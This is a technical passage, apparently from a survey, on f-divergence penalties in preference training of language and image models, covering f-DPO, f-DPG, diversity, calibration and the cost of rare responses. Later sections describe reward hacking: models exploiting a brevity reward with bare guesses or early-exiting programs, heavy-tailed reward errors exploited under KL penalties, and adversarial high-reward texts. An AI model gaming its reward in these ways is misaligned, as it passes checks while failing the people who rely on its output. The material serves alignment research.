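The two weights agree for reverse KL, so the conventional method works, but they have opposite signs for forward KL. A response that has become ten times less likely receives a large penalty, so PPO makes it even less likely. A response that has become more likely receives a small bonus. The penalty therefore drives the policy away from the reference. With JS, the penalty has the wrong sign only for responses that have become less likely. When the divergence is a term in the loss, training differentiates the penalty directly,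 and the gradient raises the probability of responses that have become too rare.

### Accuracy and diversity in dialogue

The main experiment used Anthropic's HH dataset, in which people compared an assistant's replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. The base model was Pythia 2.8B, an open model, and the training settings followed those of the original DPO work.

The DPO code computes accuracy, without generating text, as the share of held-out pairs in which the implicit reward is higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one. Because f' always increases with the density ratio u, the response with the higher reward is the one with the larger ratio, so accuracy has the same meaning under every divergence.

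To measure diversity, Wang and colleagues sampled 25 responses to each test prompt using nucleus sampling, which at each step considers only the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. Predictive entropy is the average of −log π(y|x) over a model's own responses, and is higher when the model spreads its probability more widely. Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences each response shares with the others, so lower values mean more variety. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number.

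These are all measures of wording or probability, not meaning. Twenty-five paraphrases of one answer can score as diverse, and so can incoherent text.

| Divergence | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.021 | 0.151 |
| JS | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.021 | 0.159 |
| Alpha, α = 0.3 | 59.77% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.026 | 0.199 |
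| Alpha, α = 0.5 | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.028 | 0.206 |
| Alpha, α = 0.7 | 57.42% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.027 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.029 | 0.210 |

Switching from reverse KL to forward KL lowers accuracy by 13 percentage points, raises entropy by 6% and lowers self-BLEU by 5%. JS performs almost the same as reverse KL on every measure.

Every accuracy in the table is a multiple of 1/256 (172/256 for reverse KL, 171/256 for JS and 139/256 for forward KL), which suggests a test set of 256 pairs. Each accuracy would then have a standard error of about 3 points. Reverse KL and JS would differ by a single pair, and the apparent advantage of α = 0.5 over α = 0.3 would be five pairs. The drop from reverse KL to forward KL is too large to be sampling noise.

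Sampling temperature affected variety more than the choice of divergence did. Raising the temperature flattens the token probabilities and requires no retraining. Going from 1.0 to 1.4 lowered the reverse KL model's self-BLEU from 0.880 to 0.798 and raised its distinct-2 from 0.151 to 0.657. Forward KL's self-BLEU at 1.0 was 0.834. Wang and colleagues did not measure text quality at the higher temperature, so it is unknown whether the extra variety reduced quality.

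The temperature results also give reason to distrust small differences in self-BLEU. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 should make responses more alike, and distinct-1 for the reverse KL model fell accordingly, from 0.021 to 0.009. But self-BLEU also fell, from 0.880 to 0.867, which would indicate more varied responses. JS had a small advantage over reverse KL at 1.0, but its self-BLEU was slightly higher than reverse KL's at both 0.6 and 1.4.

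### Diversity from weak fitting

The forward KL model ranked 139 of 256 pairs correctly. Random guessing would get about 128 right, and would differ from that by 11 or more nearly one time in five. Some of the model's diversity may therefore come from having barely moved away from the reference model, which was already more diverse.

The losses may explain this. In the earlier example of a 90% preference at β = 0.1, with the chosen response at its reference probability, the rejected response's log-probability must fall by 22 nats (units of the natural logarithm) under reverse KL and 23 under JS. The alpha-divergence requires a fall of 6.8 nats at α = 0.3, 5.0 at α = 0.5 and 4.0 at α = 0.7. Forward KL requires only 3.1, or 0.03 nats per token in a 100-token response. Apart from the near tie between reverse KL and JS, the smaller the required fall, the higher the entropy in the table.

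At the same β, then, forward KL changes the policy far less than reverse KL does. Reverse KL with a larger β or fewer training steps would also give a less accurate and more diverse model. The dialogue table does not compare the divergences at equal accuracy, so it cannot show that forward KL preserves more diversity than reverse KL adjusted in these ways.

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, repeated the HH experiment with Pythia 2.8B and included the model before preference training. They produced that model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred responses in HH, and also used it as the reference policy. GPT-4 judged each trained model's responses against the dataset's preferred responses and against those of the SFT model.

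| Model | Wins against preferred responses | Wins against SFT | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 33.5% | – | 3.508 | 0.096 | 0.375 |
| Reverse KL (DPO) | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.801 | 0.145 | 0.336 |
| Alpha, α = 0.1 | 47.5% | 64.0% | 3.125 | 0.123 | 0.332 |
| JS | 52.0% | 70.0% | 2.723 | 0.139 | 0.299 |
| Forward KL | 34.5% | 55.5% | 3.354 | 0.088 | 0.338 |

The entropies are on a different scale from those of Wang and colleagues, so only comparisons within a table are meaningful.

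Forward KL's win rate against the preferred responses was only one percentage point higher than the SFT model's, while DPO's was 15 points higher. Forward KL's entropy also stayed close to the SFT model's, falling about a fifth as much as DPO's. Forward KL did better in the direct comparison with the SFT model, winning 55.5% of the time. All the win rates are multiples of half a point, which is consistent with 200 comparisons, and the standard error would then be about 3.5 points. These results fit the weak-fitting explanation well.

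In another experiment, they replaced the logistic loss in forward KL f-DPO with one that gives more weight to pairs the policy already separates clearly. In theory, both losses have the same best policy, so two fully trained models should perform alike. With the new loss, the win rate against preferred responses rose from 34.5% to 39.5%, while entropy fell from 3.354 to 3.237. The five-point gain is within the noise of 200 comparisons, but if it is real, the original model had not reached its best policy.

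The alpha-divergence with α = 0.1 looks more promising. It nearly matched DPO's win rate against the preferred responses and lost only 54% as much entropy. Against the SFT model, however, it won 64.0% of comparisons, while DPO won 71.5%. Kim and colleagues chose this α because it had the best win rate of the four they tried, so the result may overstate its performance.

*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also tested forward KL f-DPO on HH with Pythia 2.8B. Forward KL had an accuracy of 54.71% and an entropy of 4.708, compared with 59.43% and 3.196 for DPO. The forward KL accuracy is close to the 54.30% that Wang and colleagues found, but the DPO accuracy is almost 8 points below their 67.19%. That difference between two papers' results for the same method, model and dataset is larger than the 4.72-point gap between DPO and forward KL in this experiment.

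More diversity did not always mean less accuracy. TDPO₂, one of the paper's own methods, adds a forward KL term for each token to the DPO loss. It had higher accuracy (67.33%) and higher entropy (4.915) than DPO. The best of Kim and colleagues' losses that keep DPO's reverse KL penalty also did better than DPO on both win rate against the preferred responses (57.0%) and entropy (3.010).

### Responses judged by GPT-4

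Wang and colleagues also tested the quality of the models' own responses, which accuracy on pairs does not measure. They had the HH models answer MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended, two-turn questions, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 with a limit of 1,024 new tokens. GPT-4 then chose between the answers of two models at a time. Under each divergence, f-DPO did about as well as PPO or better, even though PPO used the more stable version of the penalty.

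Among the f-DPO models, JS beat both reverse KL and the alpha-divergence, which did slightly better than forward KL. Wang and colleagues note that JS outperformed reverse KL here despite its lower accuracy on HH, but the two results barely conflict if the difference in accuracy was one pair. In Kim and colleagues' results, JS also won more often than DPO against the preferred responses (52.0% versus 48.5%), but slightly less often against the SFT model.

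If JS does have a small advantage, it may come from a weaker penalty rather than from the shape of the divergence. Kim and colleagues used the same β for all their losses, and at equal β, JS penalizes small departures half as strongly as reverse KL. A weaker penalty should raise the win rate and lower the entropy, and JS did both. DPO with a smaller β might do the same.

These models were also weak by current standards. In one example from Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 chose the JS model's answer about molecular biology even though that answer repeated a sentence about ribosomes over and over. The competing answer was shorter but less accurate.

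There is little evidence from newer language models. Kim and colleagues tested their own losses on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct but did not run f-DPO on either. *TokenRatio* (2026) measures diversity with predictive entropy, self-BLEU and distinct-1, and finds lower entropy and higher self-BLEU after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning. It compares DPO with other losses, but not with f-DPO under other divergences. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) compares forward KL, JS and the alpha-divergence on a Llama model, but in reinforcement learning.

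### Image generators

Sun and colleagues tried the same divergences on Stable Diffusion v1-5, a model that turns a text prompt into an image by removing noise in many steps. They built on Step-aware Preference Optimization, which compares candidate images at each step, and evaluated the trained models on 400 prompts.

The table gives some of their results. VQAScore measures how well an image matches its prompt. The next four scores come from models that predict how much people will like an image. Image similarity compares the content of images, as represented by the neural network CLIP, so lower values mean more variety. LPIPS measures how different images look, so higher values mean more variety.

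| Measure | Before training | Reverse KL | Forward KL | JS | Alpha, α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 0.601 | 0.654 | 0.646 | 0.647 | 0.630 |
| Aesthetics | 5.648 | 5.812 | 5.844 | 5.884 | 5.769 |
| ImageReward | 0.173 | 0.619 | 0.551 | 0.631 | 0.491 |
| PickScore | 20.908 | 21.621 | 21.552 | 21.635 | 21.357 |
| HPS-V2 | 26.933 | 27.801 | 27.822 | 27.850 | 27.712 |
| Image similarity | 0.799 | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.847 | 0.839 |
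| LPIPS | 0.631 | 0.609 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.639 |

JS had the highest average on all four preference scores, and Sun and colleagues recommend it as the best trade-off between preference and diversity. Its advantage over reverse KL was small. On ImageReward it was 0.012, while preference training itself had added about 0.45. ImageReward scores varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.94, so with 400 prompts each average has a standard error of about 0.05. Only the gap in aesthetics, 0.07, is large compared with its standard error of roughly 0.04. Because the models used the same prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt could be more precise, but the published tables give only averages and standard deviations.

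The diversity results are mixed. JS did better than reverse KL on six of eight measures, although on one of the six the difference was 0.0001. On image similarity, JS was the least diverse of the seven trained models. The alpha-divergence with α = 0.6 was the most diverse on five measures, including similarity and LPIPS, but it had the lowest ImageReward and PickScore of the trained models. According to Sun and colleagues, training made the main subjects of the images more alike but the details and structure more varied.

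A 2026 study of larger image generators found similarly small differences. Chiang and colleagues trained Janus-7B and LlamaGen, which generate images token by token, as a language model generates text. They used a GRPO-style reinforcement learning method, which compares several samples for each prompt and needs no critic. JS was best or tied for best in 16 of 24 comparisons across three benchmarks and four quality scores. For Janus-7B on DPG-Bench, ImageReward was 0.837 under JS, 0.833 under forward KL and 0.815 under reverse KL. But for LlamaGen on GenAI-Bench, reverse KL was best on all four scores.

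On DPG-Bench, LlamaGen's images were the most perceptually varied under reverse KL and the least varied under forward KL, despite forward KL's reputation for being mass-covering. LPIPS was 0.559 under reverse KL, 0.544 under JS and 0.528 under forward KL. Chiang and colleagues changed only the divergence and kept the penalty strength fixed, so JS again had a weaker penalty near the reference.

### The calibration bound

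Wang and colleagues also tested whether keeping a policy near its reference preserves its calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability of being correct are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. OpenAI had reported in 2023 that RLHF worsened GPT-4's calibration.

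Their theorem limits how much ECE can differ between two policies, π₁ and π₂. For KL, the limit is

ECE(π₁) − ECE(π₂) ≤ E[2√(2 KL(π₁‖π₂))],

where the average runs over prompts. If π₂ is a well-calibrated reference and π₁ stays close to it, π₁ should be well calibrated too.

The proof starts with the error on a single prompt, which is the sum over responses of the model's probability times the gap between that probability and the true one. Replacing one policy with another changes this error by at most four times the total variation between them. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL/2), so the bound is 4√(KL/2).

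ECE cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when KL is below 0.125 nats, and even a KL of 0.01 allows ECE to rise by 0.28. A policy that starts with two equally likely responses exceeds 0.125 nats when their probabilities shift to about 75% and 25%. For longer text, KL adds up across tokens, so a 100-token response reaches 0.125 nats at an average of 0.00125 nats per token. The corresponding JS bound, 4√(2 JS) with JS in its conventional scale, stops being informative at 0.031.

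The proof also wrongly treats ECE as equal to an error measured separately for each prompt. ECE groups all predictions made with the same confidence, whichever prompt they answer, so errors on different prompts can cancel. The bound holds for the per-prompt error but can fail for ECE.

For example, suppose that answer A is correct for half of all prompts and answer B for the other half. A model that always assigns each answer a probability of 50% has an ECE of zero, because its predictions are right half the time. If it instead assigns the correct answer 51% when that answer is A and 52% when it is B, the answers at each confidence level are either all right or all wrong. The errors no longer cancel, and ECE jumps to 0.485, while the bound allows an increase of only about 0.06. Researchers usually sort predictions into a few broad confidence ranges, which hides jumps like this one.

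To test the connection, Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on HH under reverse KL, JS, forward KL and three alpha-divergences, with β at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. ECE rose during training, and a larger β limited the rise. This is expected if moving away from the reference harms calibration, but the experiment did not compare the increase in ECE with the bound. Comparing curves at equal β also cannot show which divergence protects calibration best, since the same β allows very different departures from the reference under different divergences.

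The test also measured only the model's confidence in choosing between two existing responses. Wang and colleagues scored the chosen and rejected responses in the dataset, converted the two scores into probabilities and checked how often the model favored the chosen one. The model did not generate answers, so it could be well calibrated on this choice and still be overconfident about the answers it writes itself.

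## Total variation and the cost of improbable responses

Total variation (TV) and chi-squared have no f-DPO loss because they fail the conditions of Wang and colleagues' theorem. Either can still be the penalty in reinforcement learning, which doesn't need to recover a reward from the policy. TV penalizes the policy only slightly for adopting a response that the reference almost never gives, while chi-squared penalizes it so heavily that the policy can hardly adopt the response at all. The difference comes from the slope of f at large density ratios.

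### A one-in-a-million response

Suppose a response has probability q under the reference and the policy raises it to m, taking the mass proportionally from all other responses. Its density ratio becomes m/q, and the ratio of every other response becomes (1 − m)/(1 − q). The divergence is

q f(m/q) + (1 − q) f((1 − m)/(1 − q)).

When q is very small, the first term is close to m times the limit of f' at infinity, written f'(∞), and the second is close to f(1 − m). If f'(∞) is finite, the penalty therefore approaches

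m f'(∞) + f(1 − m),

which does not contain q. Making the response a thousand times rarer would not make it more expensive. If f'(∞) is infinite, the penalty keeps growing as q shrinks.

The table gives the penalty, before multiplying by β, for a response that receives half the probability mass. The last column shows how much probability the best policy gives to a one-in-a-million response if a reward model overrates that response by 1, all other responses have equal rewards, and β = 0.1.

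| Divergence | Penalty, q = one in a million | Penalty, q = one in a trillion | Probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 250,000 | 250 billion | 0.0006% |
| Reverse KL | 6.2 | 13.1 | 2.2% |
| Alpha, α = 1/2 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 96% |
| Forward KL | 0.69 | 0.69 | 90% |
| TV | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| JS | 0.43 | 0.43 | 99.995% |

Under the last four penalties, a single scoring error of this size gives the response most of the policy's probability. Doubling β for JS, to match the KLs near the reference, only reduces the response's probability to 99.3%. Reverse KL gives the response 2.2%, and would give it about two in 100 million if its reference probability were one in a trillion.

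TV is at most 1, and JS in this scaling is at most 2 log 2 (about 1.39). Forward KL has no upper limit, but it becomes large only when other responses lose nearly all their probability. It reaches 4.6 when the rare response holds 99% of the probability, and almost none of that comes from the rare response.

Individual responses from a language model often have probabilities far below one in a million. For example, a particular 100-token response whose tokens each have probability 1/2 has a probability of about 10^(−30), and giving it half the mass produces a reverse KL of 34 nats. Giving half the mass to a habit such as flattering the user produces a much smaller reverse KL, because many different responses share the habit. If the policy raises their probabilities in proportion, q is their combined probability under the reference. The reference probability q can also be exactly zero. *Principled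 Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) points out that a policy can then be within a TV distance ε of the best policy and still have an infinite reverse KL from the reference, because it gives probability ε to a response that the reference never produces.

A weak penalty on rare responses helps when the rare response is better. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this case for offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed dataset, in *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization*. In their example, the reference policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.98 and 0.02, and the rare one is worth 0.6 more. The best policy takes the rare action 6.3% of the time under reverse KL (which they call forward KL) and 90.5% under JS.

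Much of that contrast comes from the strength of the penalty. The figures are consistent with a β of 0.5 for both divergences, with JS in its conventional scale, which penalizes small departures from the reference a quarter as strongly as reverse KL does. When the two penalties have the same strength near the reference, JS gives the rare action 12.3%, which is still about twice the reverse KL figure but far below 90.5%.

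### The best policy under total variation

Because TV depends only on how much probability moves, any probability that leaves a response should go to the response with the highest reward. Moving probability m there from response y raises the expected reward by m(r_max − r(y)) and the penalty by βm, so the move improves the objective exactly when r_max − r(y) exceeds β. Every response whose reward is more than β below r_max therefore loses all its probability, while those less than β below it keep theirs. If the gap is exactly β, moving the probability leaves the objective unchanged.

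The three responses in the f-DPO example have reference probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and rewards (0, 1, 2). With β = 1.5, response A loses all its probability because its reward is more than β below the best, while B keeps its 0.4 because its reward is only 1 below. The best policy is therefore (0, 0.4, 0.6). Its average reward is 1.6 and its penalty is 0.75, which leaves a total of 0.85, compared with 0.6 for the reference.

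The best policy changes only when β crosses one of the reward gaps. It is the reference policy when β is above 2, (0, 0.4, 0.6) when β is between 1 and 2, and (0, 0, 1) when β is below 1. With a smooth divergence, the policy would change gradually as β changes.

This solution is simpler than any in the f-DPO table, but the rewards cannot be recovered from the policy. If C's reward is 2, the policy (0, 0.4, 0.6) is consistent with any reward for B between 0.5 and 2 and any reward for A below 0.5.

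The reference probability of the top response appears nowhere in the rule. If a nonsensical text has the highest score among all possible texts, it collects the probability of every response more than β below it. (This danger belongs to TV as a penalty; as a distance to an explicit target, TV leaves the target itself as the best policy.)

### Truncated policies

Chi-squared also allows the best policy to drop responses, but the ones that remain still vary with reward. The general solution that Latham and Moharrami give for strictly convex generators is u = (f')⁻¹((r − λ)/β), with u = 0 wherever (r − λ)/β is at or below the limit of f' at zero. For chi-squared, with f(u) = (u − 1)², it becomes

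u = max(0, 1 + (r − λ)/(2β)).

The density ratio is a linear function of the reward, set to zero wherever that function would be negative. Total variation needs the separate argument above because its generator consists of two linear pieces and so is not strictly convex.

Latham and Moharrami also extend the result to a power family that contains the alpha-divergences. In the convention used here, the solution for this family is u = (1 − α(r − λ)/β)^(−1/α), and truncation occurs only when α is negative. At α = −1, the divergence is half of chi-squared.

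Their proposition contains a second condition, which applies when f'(∞) is finite: λ must be greater than r_max − β f'(∞). This limits how much probability the other responses can keep. For a response whose reward is Δ below the best, substituting the limit into the general solution gives

- u < β/Δ under forward KL;
- u < 1/(e^(Δ/β) − 1) under JS.

Neither bound depends on how rare the best response is. With Δ = 1 and β = 0.1, forward KL leaves the other responses with less than a tenth of their reference probability, and the remaining probability must go to the best response. This explains the 90% in the first table.

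Some divergences, such as forward and reverse KL, never reduce a response's probability to zero in the optimal policy, but they may leave it far too small to matter. Suppose β = 0.1 and a common response has a reward 10 higher than another response. Under forward KL, the worse response keeps about 1% of its reference probability. Under reverse KL, its probability relative to the better response's shrinks by a factor of about e^(−100) from the reference policy, which is too small to distinguish from zero with any practical amount of sampling.

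Zhu and colleagues consider truncation useful because it removes low-value actions from the policy. They obtain it by expanding f in powers of u − 1 and keeping only the squared term, which turns every smooth divergence into a multiple of chi-squared. Dropping the other terms also changes how the penalty treats large ratios. In their two-action example, JS gives the rare action 90.5%, but JS cut off at the squared term gives it 11%. The full expansion of JS around u = 1 is valid only for ratios up to 2, and the rare action's ratio was 45. Their error bound therefore assumes that the ratio has been clipped to an interval around 1.

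### Detecting a new kind of response

The limit at infinity also determines whether a divergence works as an alarm. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, consider a policy that behaves like the reference most of the time but has invented a new kind of response, a new mode, which it uses with probability ε:

π = (1 − ε) π_ref + ε π_new.

Since π is at least (1 − ε)π_ref everywhere, the forward KL is at most −log(1 − ε), whatever the new responses are. Reverse KL has no such bound, because it averages over the policy's own samples, which include the new responses. For example, suppose the reference is a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the policy moves 10% of its mass to an identical curve centered elsewhere. Reverse KL is about 0.9 when the centers are 5 apart and about 4.7 when they are 10 apart, while forward KL stays near 0.1.

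Li and colleagues then measured both directions on language models, each trained with a single reward for 300 steps. On mathematics problems, one reward was for correct answers and another was for responses shorter than 200 tokens. A model can easily exploit the brevity reward with a bare guess of about nine tokens.

| Model | Training reward | Reverse KL per token | Forward KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
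| Qwen3-1.7B | Brevity | 3.47 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Correctness | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-4B | Brevity | 4.18 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | Correctness | 1.01 | 0.68 |

Reverse KL was 12 times as high for brevity as for correctness on the smaller model and 4 times as high on the larger one. Forward KL showed no difference on the smaller model and ranked the two in the wrong order on the larger one. On programming tasks, where the exploits were programs that exited early, both directions ranked them correctly, but the ratios were 12 to 21 for reverse KL and 5 to 13 for forward KL.

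Dividing by length strongly affects this comparison. A nine-token response at 3.47 nats per token has a total reverse KL of about 31 nats. If the correctness-trained model wrote about 328 tokens, its average after full training, its total was about 95 nats. The usual objective penalizes whole responses, and on that scale the exploit may have been the smaller departure.

The mixture is also too simple a description of these models. The untrained 1.7B model's responses averaged 479 tokens, so a forward KL of 0.16 per token is about 77 nats per response. The bound −log(1 − ε) allows a value that large only if the policy almost never behaves as it did before training. The measurements support the prediction that reverse KL is more sensitive to these exploits per token, but they do not test the bound.

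### When reverse KL is not enough

The marginal penalty under reverse KL rises only logarithmically, and in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that this can be too slow. They model the measured reward as true utility plus an error, and study the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are more common than under any exponential distribution.

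Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability t^(−3) under the reference, for t of at least 1. A policy raises the probability of rewards above t to 10/t and otherwise matches the reference. Rewards above t average 1.5t, so the average reward rises by about 15 for any large t. The reverse KL, however, falls from 0.15 at t = 1,000 to 0.0003 at t = 1 million. The policy can therefore get the same increase in reward with almost no penalty by exploiting rarer and larger errors in the reward.

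By the general theorem, if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, then for any chosen reward level and any positive KL limit, some policy has an average reward above that level and a reverse KL below that limit. The normalizing constant Z(x) is then infinite for every β, so the penalized objective has no maximum. If true utility is light-tailed, a policy with a reverse KL near zero has nearly the same utility as the reference, however high its reward. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

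The exploit fails when rewards have light tails. If rewards above t have probability e^(−t), the penalty for moving a unit of probability there and the resulting gain in reward both grow about as fast as t.

A penalty with a steeper slope can stop the exploit even with heavy tails. For any policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

increase in average reward ≤ √(χ² × variance of the reward under the reference).

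In the t^(−3) example, the variance is 0.75, so gaining 15 requires a chi-squared of at least 300. The policies described above have chi-squared values of 100,000 and 100 million. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove related guarantees for Rényi divergences, a family whose order-2 member is log(1 + χ²). Their guarantees cover tails of the form exp(−t^θ), including the heavy-tailed range θ < 1. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with adversarial tokens, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the measured reward closer to the intended one than KL did.

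*Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares chi-squared and KL penalties in five environments, one of them RLHF, and finds that chi-squared often prevents reward hacking better. The comparison uses the best penalty strength β for each divergence, so a mismatch in β probably doesn't explain the result. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post on the heavy-tail theorems, suggests a simpler alternative, a hard cap on how much more likely any action can become. With a cap of 100, the one-in-a-million response could not exceed a probability of one in 10,000.

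Real reward models may not have heavy-tailed errors. A language model with a limited response length has finitely many possible responses, so their rewards are bounded and the theorem cannot hold exactly. It can still be a good approximation if the largest errors are large enough. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with reward models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat with the larger reward model. The rewards looked approximately normally distributed, except for the larger model's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

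They also searched for adversarial texts. The highest-scoring one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a reverse KL of 13.35 nats, and its average reward would rise by only 0.02 or 0.03. With the same KL, a policy could instead sample only from the top 1/630,000 of its ordinary responses, which would raise the reward far more. However, producing the adversarial text 1% of the time gives a TV of only 0.01, so under a TV penalty the gain in reward would exceed the penalty even at β = 1.

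A policy that could exploit a heavy tail may also be hard to reach by training. A commenter on the blog post objected that the model would have to sample some of the extreme responses to learn them, and that their huge rewards would make them easy to spot. The post had said that such a policy was impossible to distinguish from the reference by its actions, but "impossible" was changed to "difficult" after the objection.

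Light tails do not guarantee a good result either. Kwa and colleagues prove that utility grows without limit as β falls to zero if utility is unbounded, both it and the error are light-tailed, and the two are independent. They expect independence to fail in practice, and give an example of what can then go wrong. Let utility be normal with variance 1, and let the error be normal with variance 4 when utility is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of utility, but the highest measured rewards come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors. As the selection gets stricter, the average utility therefore approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at zero, but responses with utility near 1 need smaller errors to reach a high reward, so they come to dominate.)

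## Policy gradients toward an explicit target: f-DPG

In f-DPG, Go and colleagues train the policy π to minimize D_f(π, p), its divergence from an explicit target distribution p. DPG stands for distributional policy gradient, an earlier method that used only forward KL. If the model can represent p, then p is the best policy under every divergence, so the choice mainly affects how quickly training approaches p and how close it gets.

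### Three kinds of target

The trainer must be able to score any text under the target, but does not need to sample from it. An unnormalized score P(y) is enough, where p(y) = P(y)/Z and Z is the sum of P over all texts. Go and colleagues build such scores in three ways.

A hard constraint gives the pass-or-fail target described earlier, P(y) = π_ref(y) b(y), where b(y) is 1 if y passes and 0 if it fails. When normalized, this target has the smallest KL(p‖π_ref) of all distributions p that produce only passing texts.

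A reward-tilted reference has P(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), the solution of ordinary KL-penalized training.

A distributional constraint concerns the whole collection of outputs. No single biography can be "half about women", but a model's biographies can be. The target is

P(y) = π_ref(y) exp(Σ λ_i φ_i(y)),

where each φ_i measures a feature of the text and the coefficients λ_i are set so that the features have the desired averages. Suppose 10% of a model's biographies use mostly female pronouns. To reach 50%, those texts need nine times their original weight relative to the others, so λ = log 9, or about 2.2. The formula is the same as for a reward-tilted reference, but λ comes from the desired share instead of from a chosen reward and β. Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, pursue a similar goal with reinforcement learning: they match the distribution of a category of outputs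 to a specified one, and test the method on mathematics and programming.

For tasks with prompts, such as summarization, each prompt has its own target and Z, and training minimizes the average divergence over prompts.

### The gradient

The divergence is an average over p, which the trainer cannot sample from. The main theorem of f-DPG turns its gradient into an average over the policy's own samples:

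∇D_f(π, p) = E[f'(π/p) ∇log π], with y drawn from π.

The proof starts from the divergence, which is the sum of p f(π/p) over all texts. Differentiating each term with respect to the model's parameters gives f'(π/p) ∇π, because the factor p cancels the 1/p from the chain rule. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, the sum of these terms is the average above.

For texts with zero probability under the target, differentiating the extra term in the divergence gives the same formula with f'(π/p) replaced by f'(∞), the limit of f' at infinity. The theorem also requires either that the policy always give nonzero probability to every text that has nonzero probability under the target, or that the set of texts with nonzero probability under the policy stay the same during training. A softmax language model meets both conditions.

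In ordinary policy gradient training, the gradient of the average reward is E[r ∇log π]. Minimizing the divergence therefore works like maximizing a reward of −f'(π/p), which Go and colleagues call a pseudo-reward. Unlike a real reward, it changes as the policy changes. Their printed algorithm adds the divergence gradient to the parameters, which would move the policy away from the target. The step should subtract it, as in the version given in *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026).

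For reverse KL and a reward-tilted target, the pseudo-reward is

−log(π/p) − 1 = r/β − log(π/π_ref) − log Z − 1.

The last two terms are constants, so they do not affect the average gradient. Multiplying the rest by β gives r − β log(π/π_ref), the usual reward with a KL penalty. RLHF is thus f-DPG with this target and divergence.

For forward KL, the pseudo-reward is p/π. Weighting the policy's samples by p/π turns an average over π into an average over p, so the expected gradient is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning on texts sampled from the target.

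### The baseline and the normalizing constant

The trainer can subtract any constant B, called a baseline, from the pseudo-reward without biasing the gradient, because the policy's probabilities always sum to one and the average of ∇log π is therefore zero. A well-chosen baseline reduces noise. Go and colleagues use a moving average of past pseudo-rewards, except for forward KL, where the average of p/π is exactly 1.

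f-DPG estimates Z from the samples that training already draws. Z is the average of P(y)/π(y) over the policy's samples, so f-DPG keeps a running average of this ratio over all samples so far, dividing each sample's P(y) by the probability the policy gave it when it was drawn. In tests where Go and colleagues could calculate Z, the estimates converged to the true value, and using the true value throughout made no significant difference.

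If the estimate of Z is c times the true value, the pseudo-reward becomes −f'(cπ/p). This is the pseudo-reward for another convex generator, f(cu)/c, so p is still a best policy, which may explain why errors in Z do little harm. Li and Li (2026) prove a version of this result in *LAD* and use it to leave out the normalizing constant.

A wrong Z can change the path that training takes. Under reverse KL it adds a constant that doesn't affect the average gradient, and under forward KL it only rescales the gradient. Under JS, a large underestimate of Z makes the divergence behave like reverse KL, and a large overestimate makes it behave like forward KL. TV is the exception to the general result. Its generator is linear on either side of a kink, and when a wrong Z misplaces the kink, p is only one of many policies that minimize the loss.

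### Comparing the pseudo-rewards

The table gives the pseudo-rewards without their constants. A ratio p/π of 100 means the policy gives a text one hundredth of its probability under the target, and a ratio of 0 means the text has zero probability under the target.

| Divergence | Pseudo-reward | p/π = 100 | p/π = 1 | p/π = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | p/π | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Reverse KL | log(p/π) | 4.6 | 0 | −∞ |
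| JS | log(1 + p/π) − log 2 | 3.9 | 0 | −0.69 |
| TV | +0.5 if p/π > 1, −0.5 if p/π < 1 | 0.5 | jumps | −0.5 |

Subtracting the baseline of 1 changes the forward KL row to 99, 0 and −1. Forward KL therefore pushes the policy strongly toward texts to which it gives too little probability, and only weakly away from forbidden ones. A text with p/π = 10,000 counts about as much as a hundred texts with p/π = 100, so one rare sample can dominate an update. Under JS, the weights for these two ratios are 8.5 and 3.9.

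This difference may not appear at the start of training. Suppose the target requires a word that one text in 1,000 contains. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so p/π is 1,000 for every text with the word and 0 for every other text. Because the ratio takes only two values, the forward KL and JS gradients differ only in scale once the baseline is subtracted. Forward KL becomes noisier than JS later, when the policy has raised the probability of some texts with the word much more than others.

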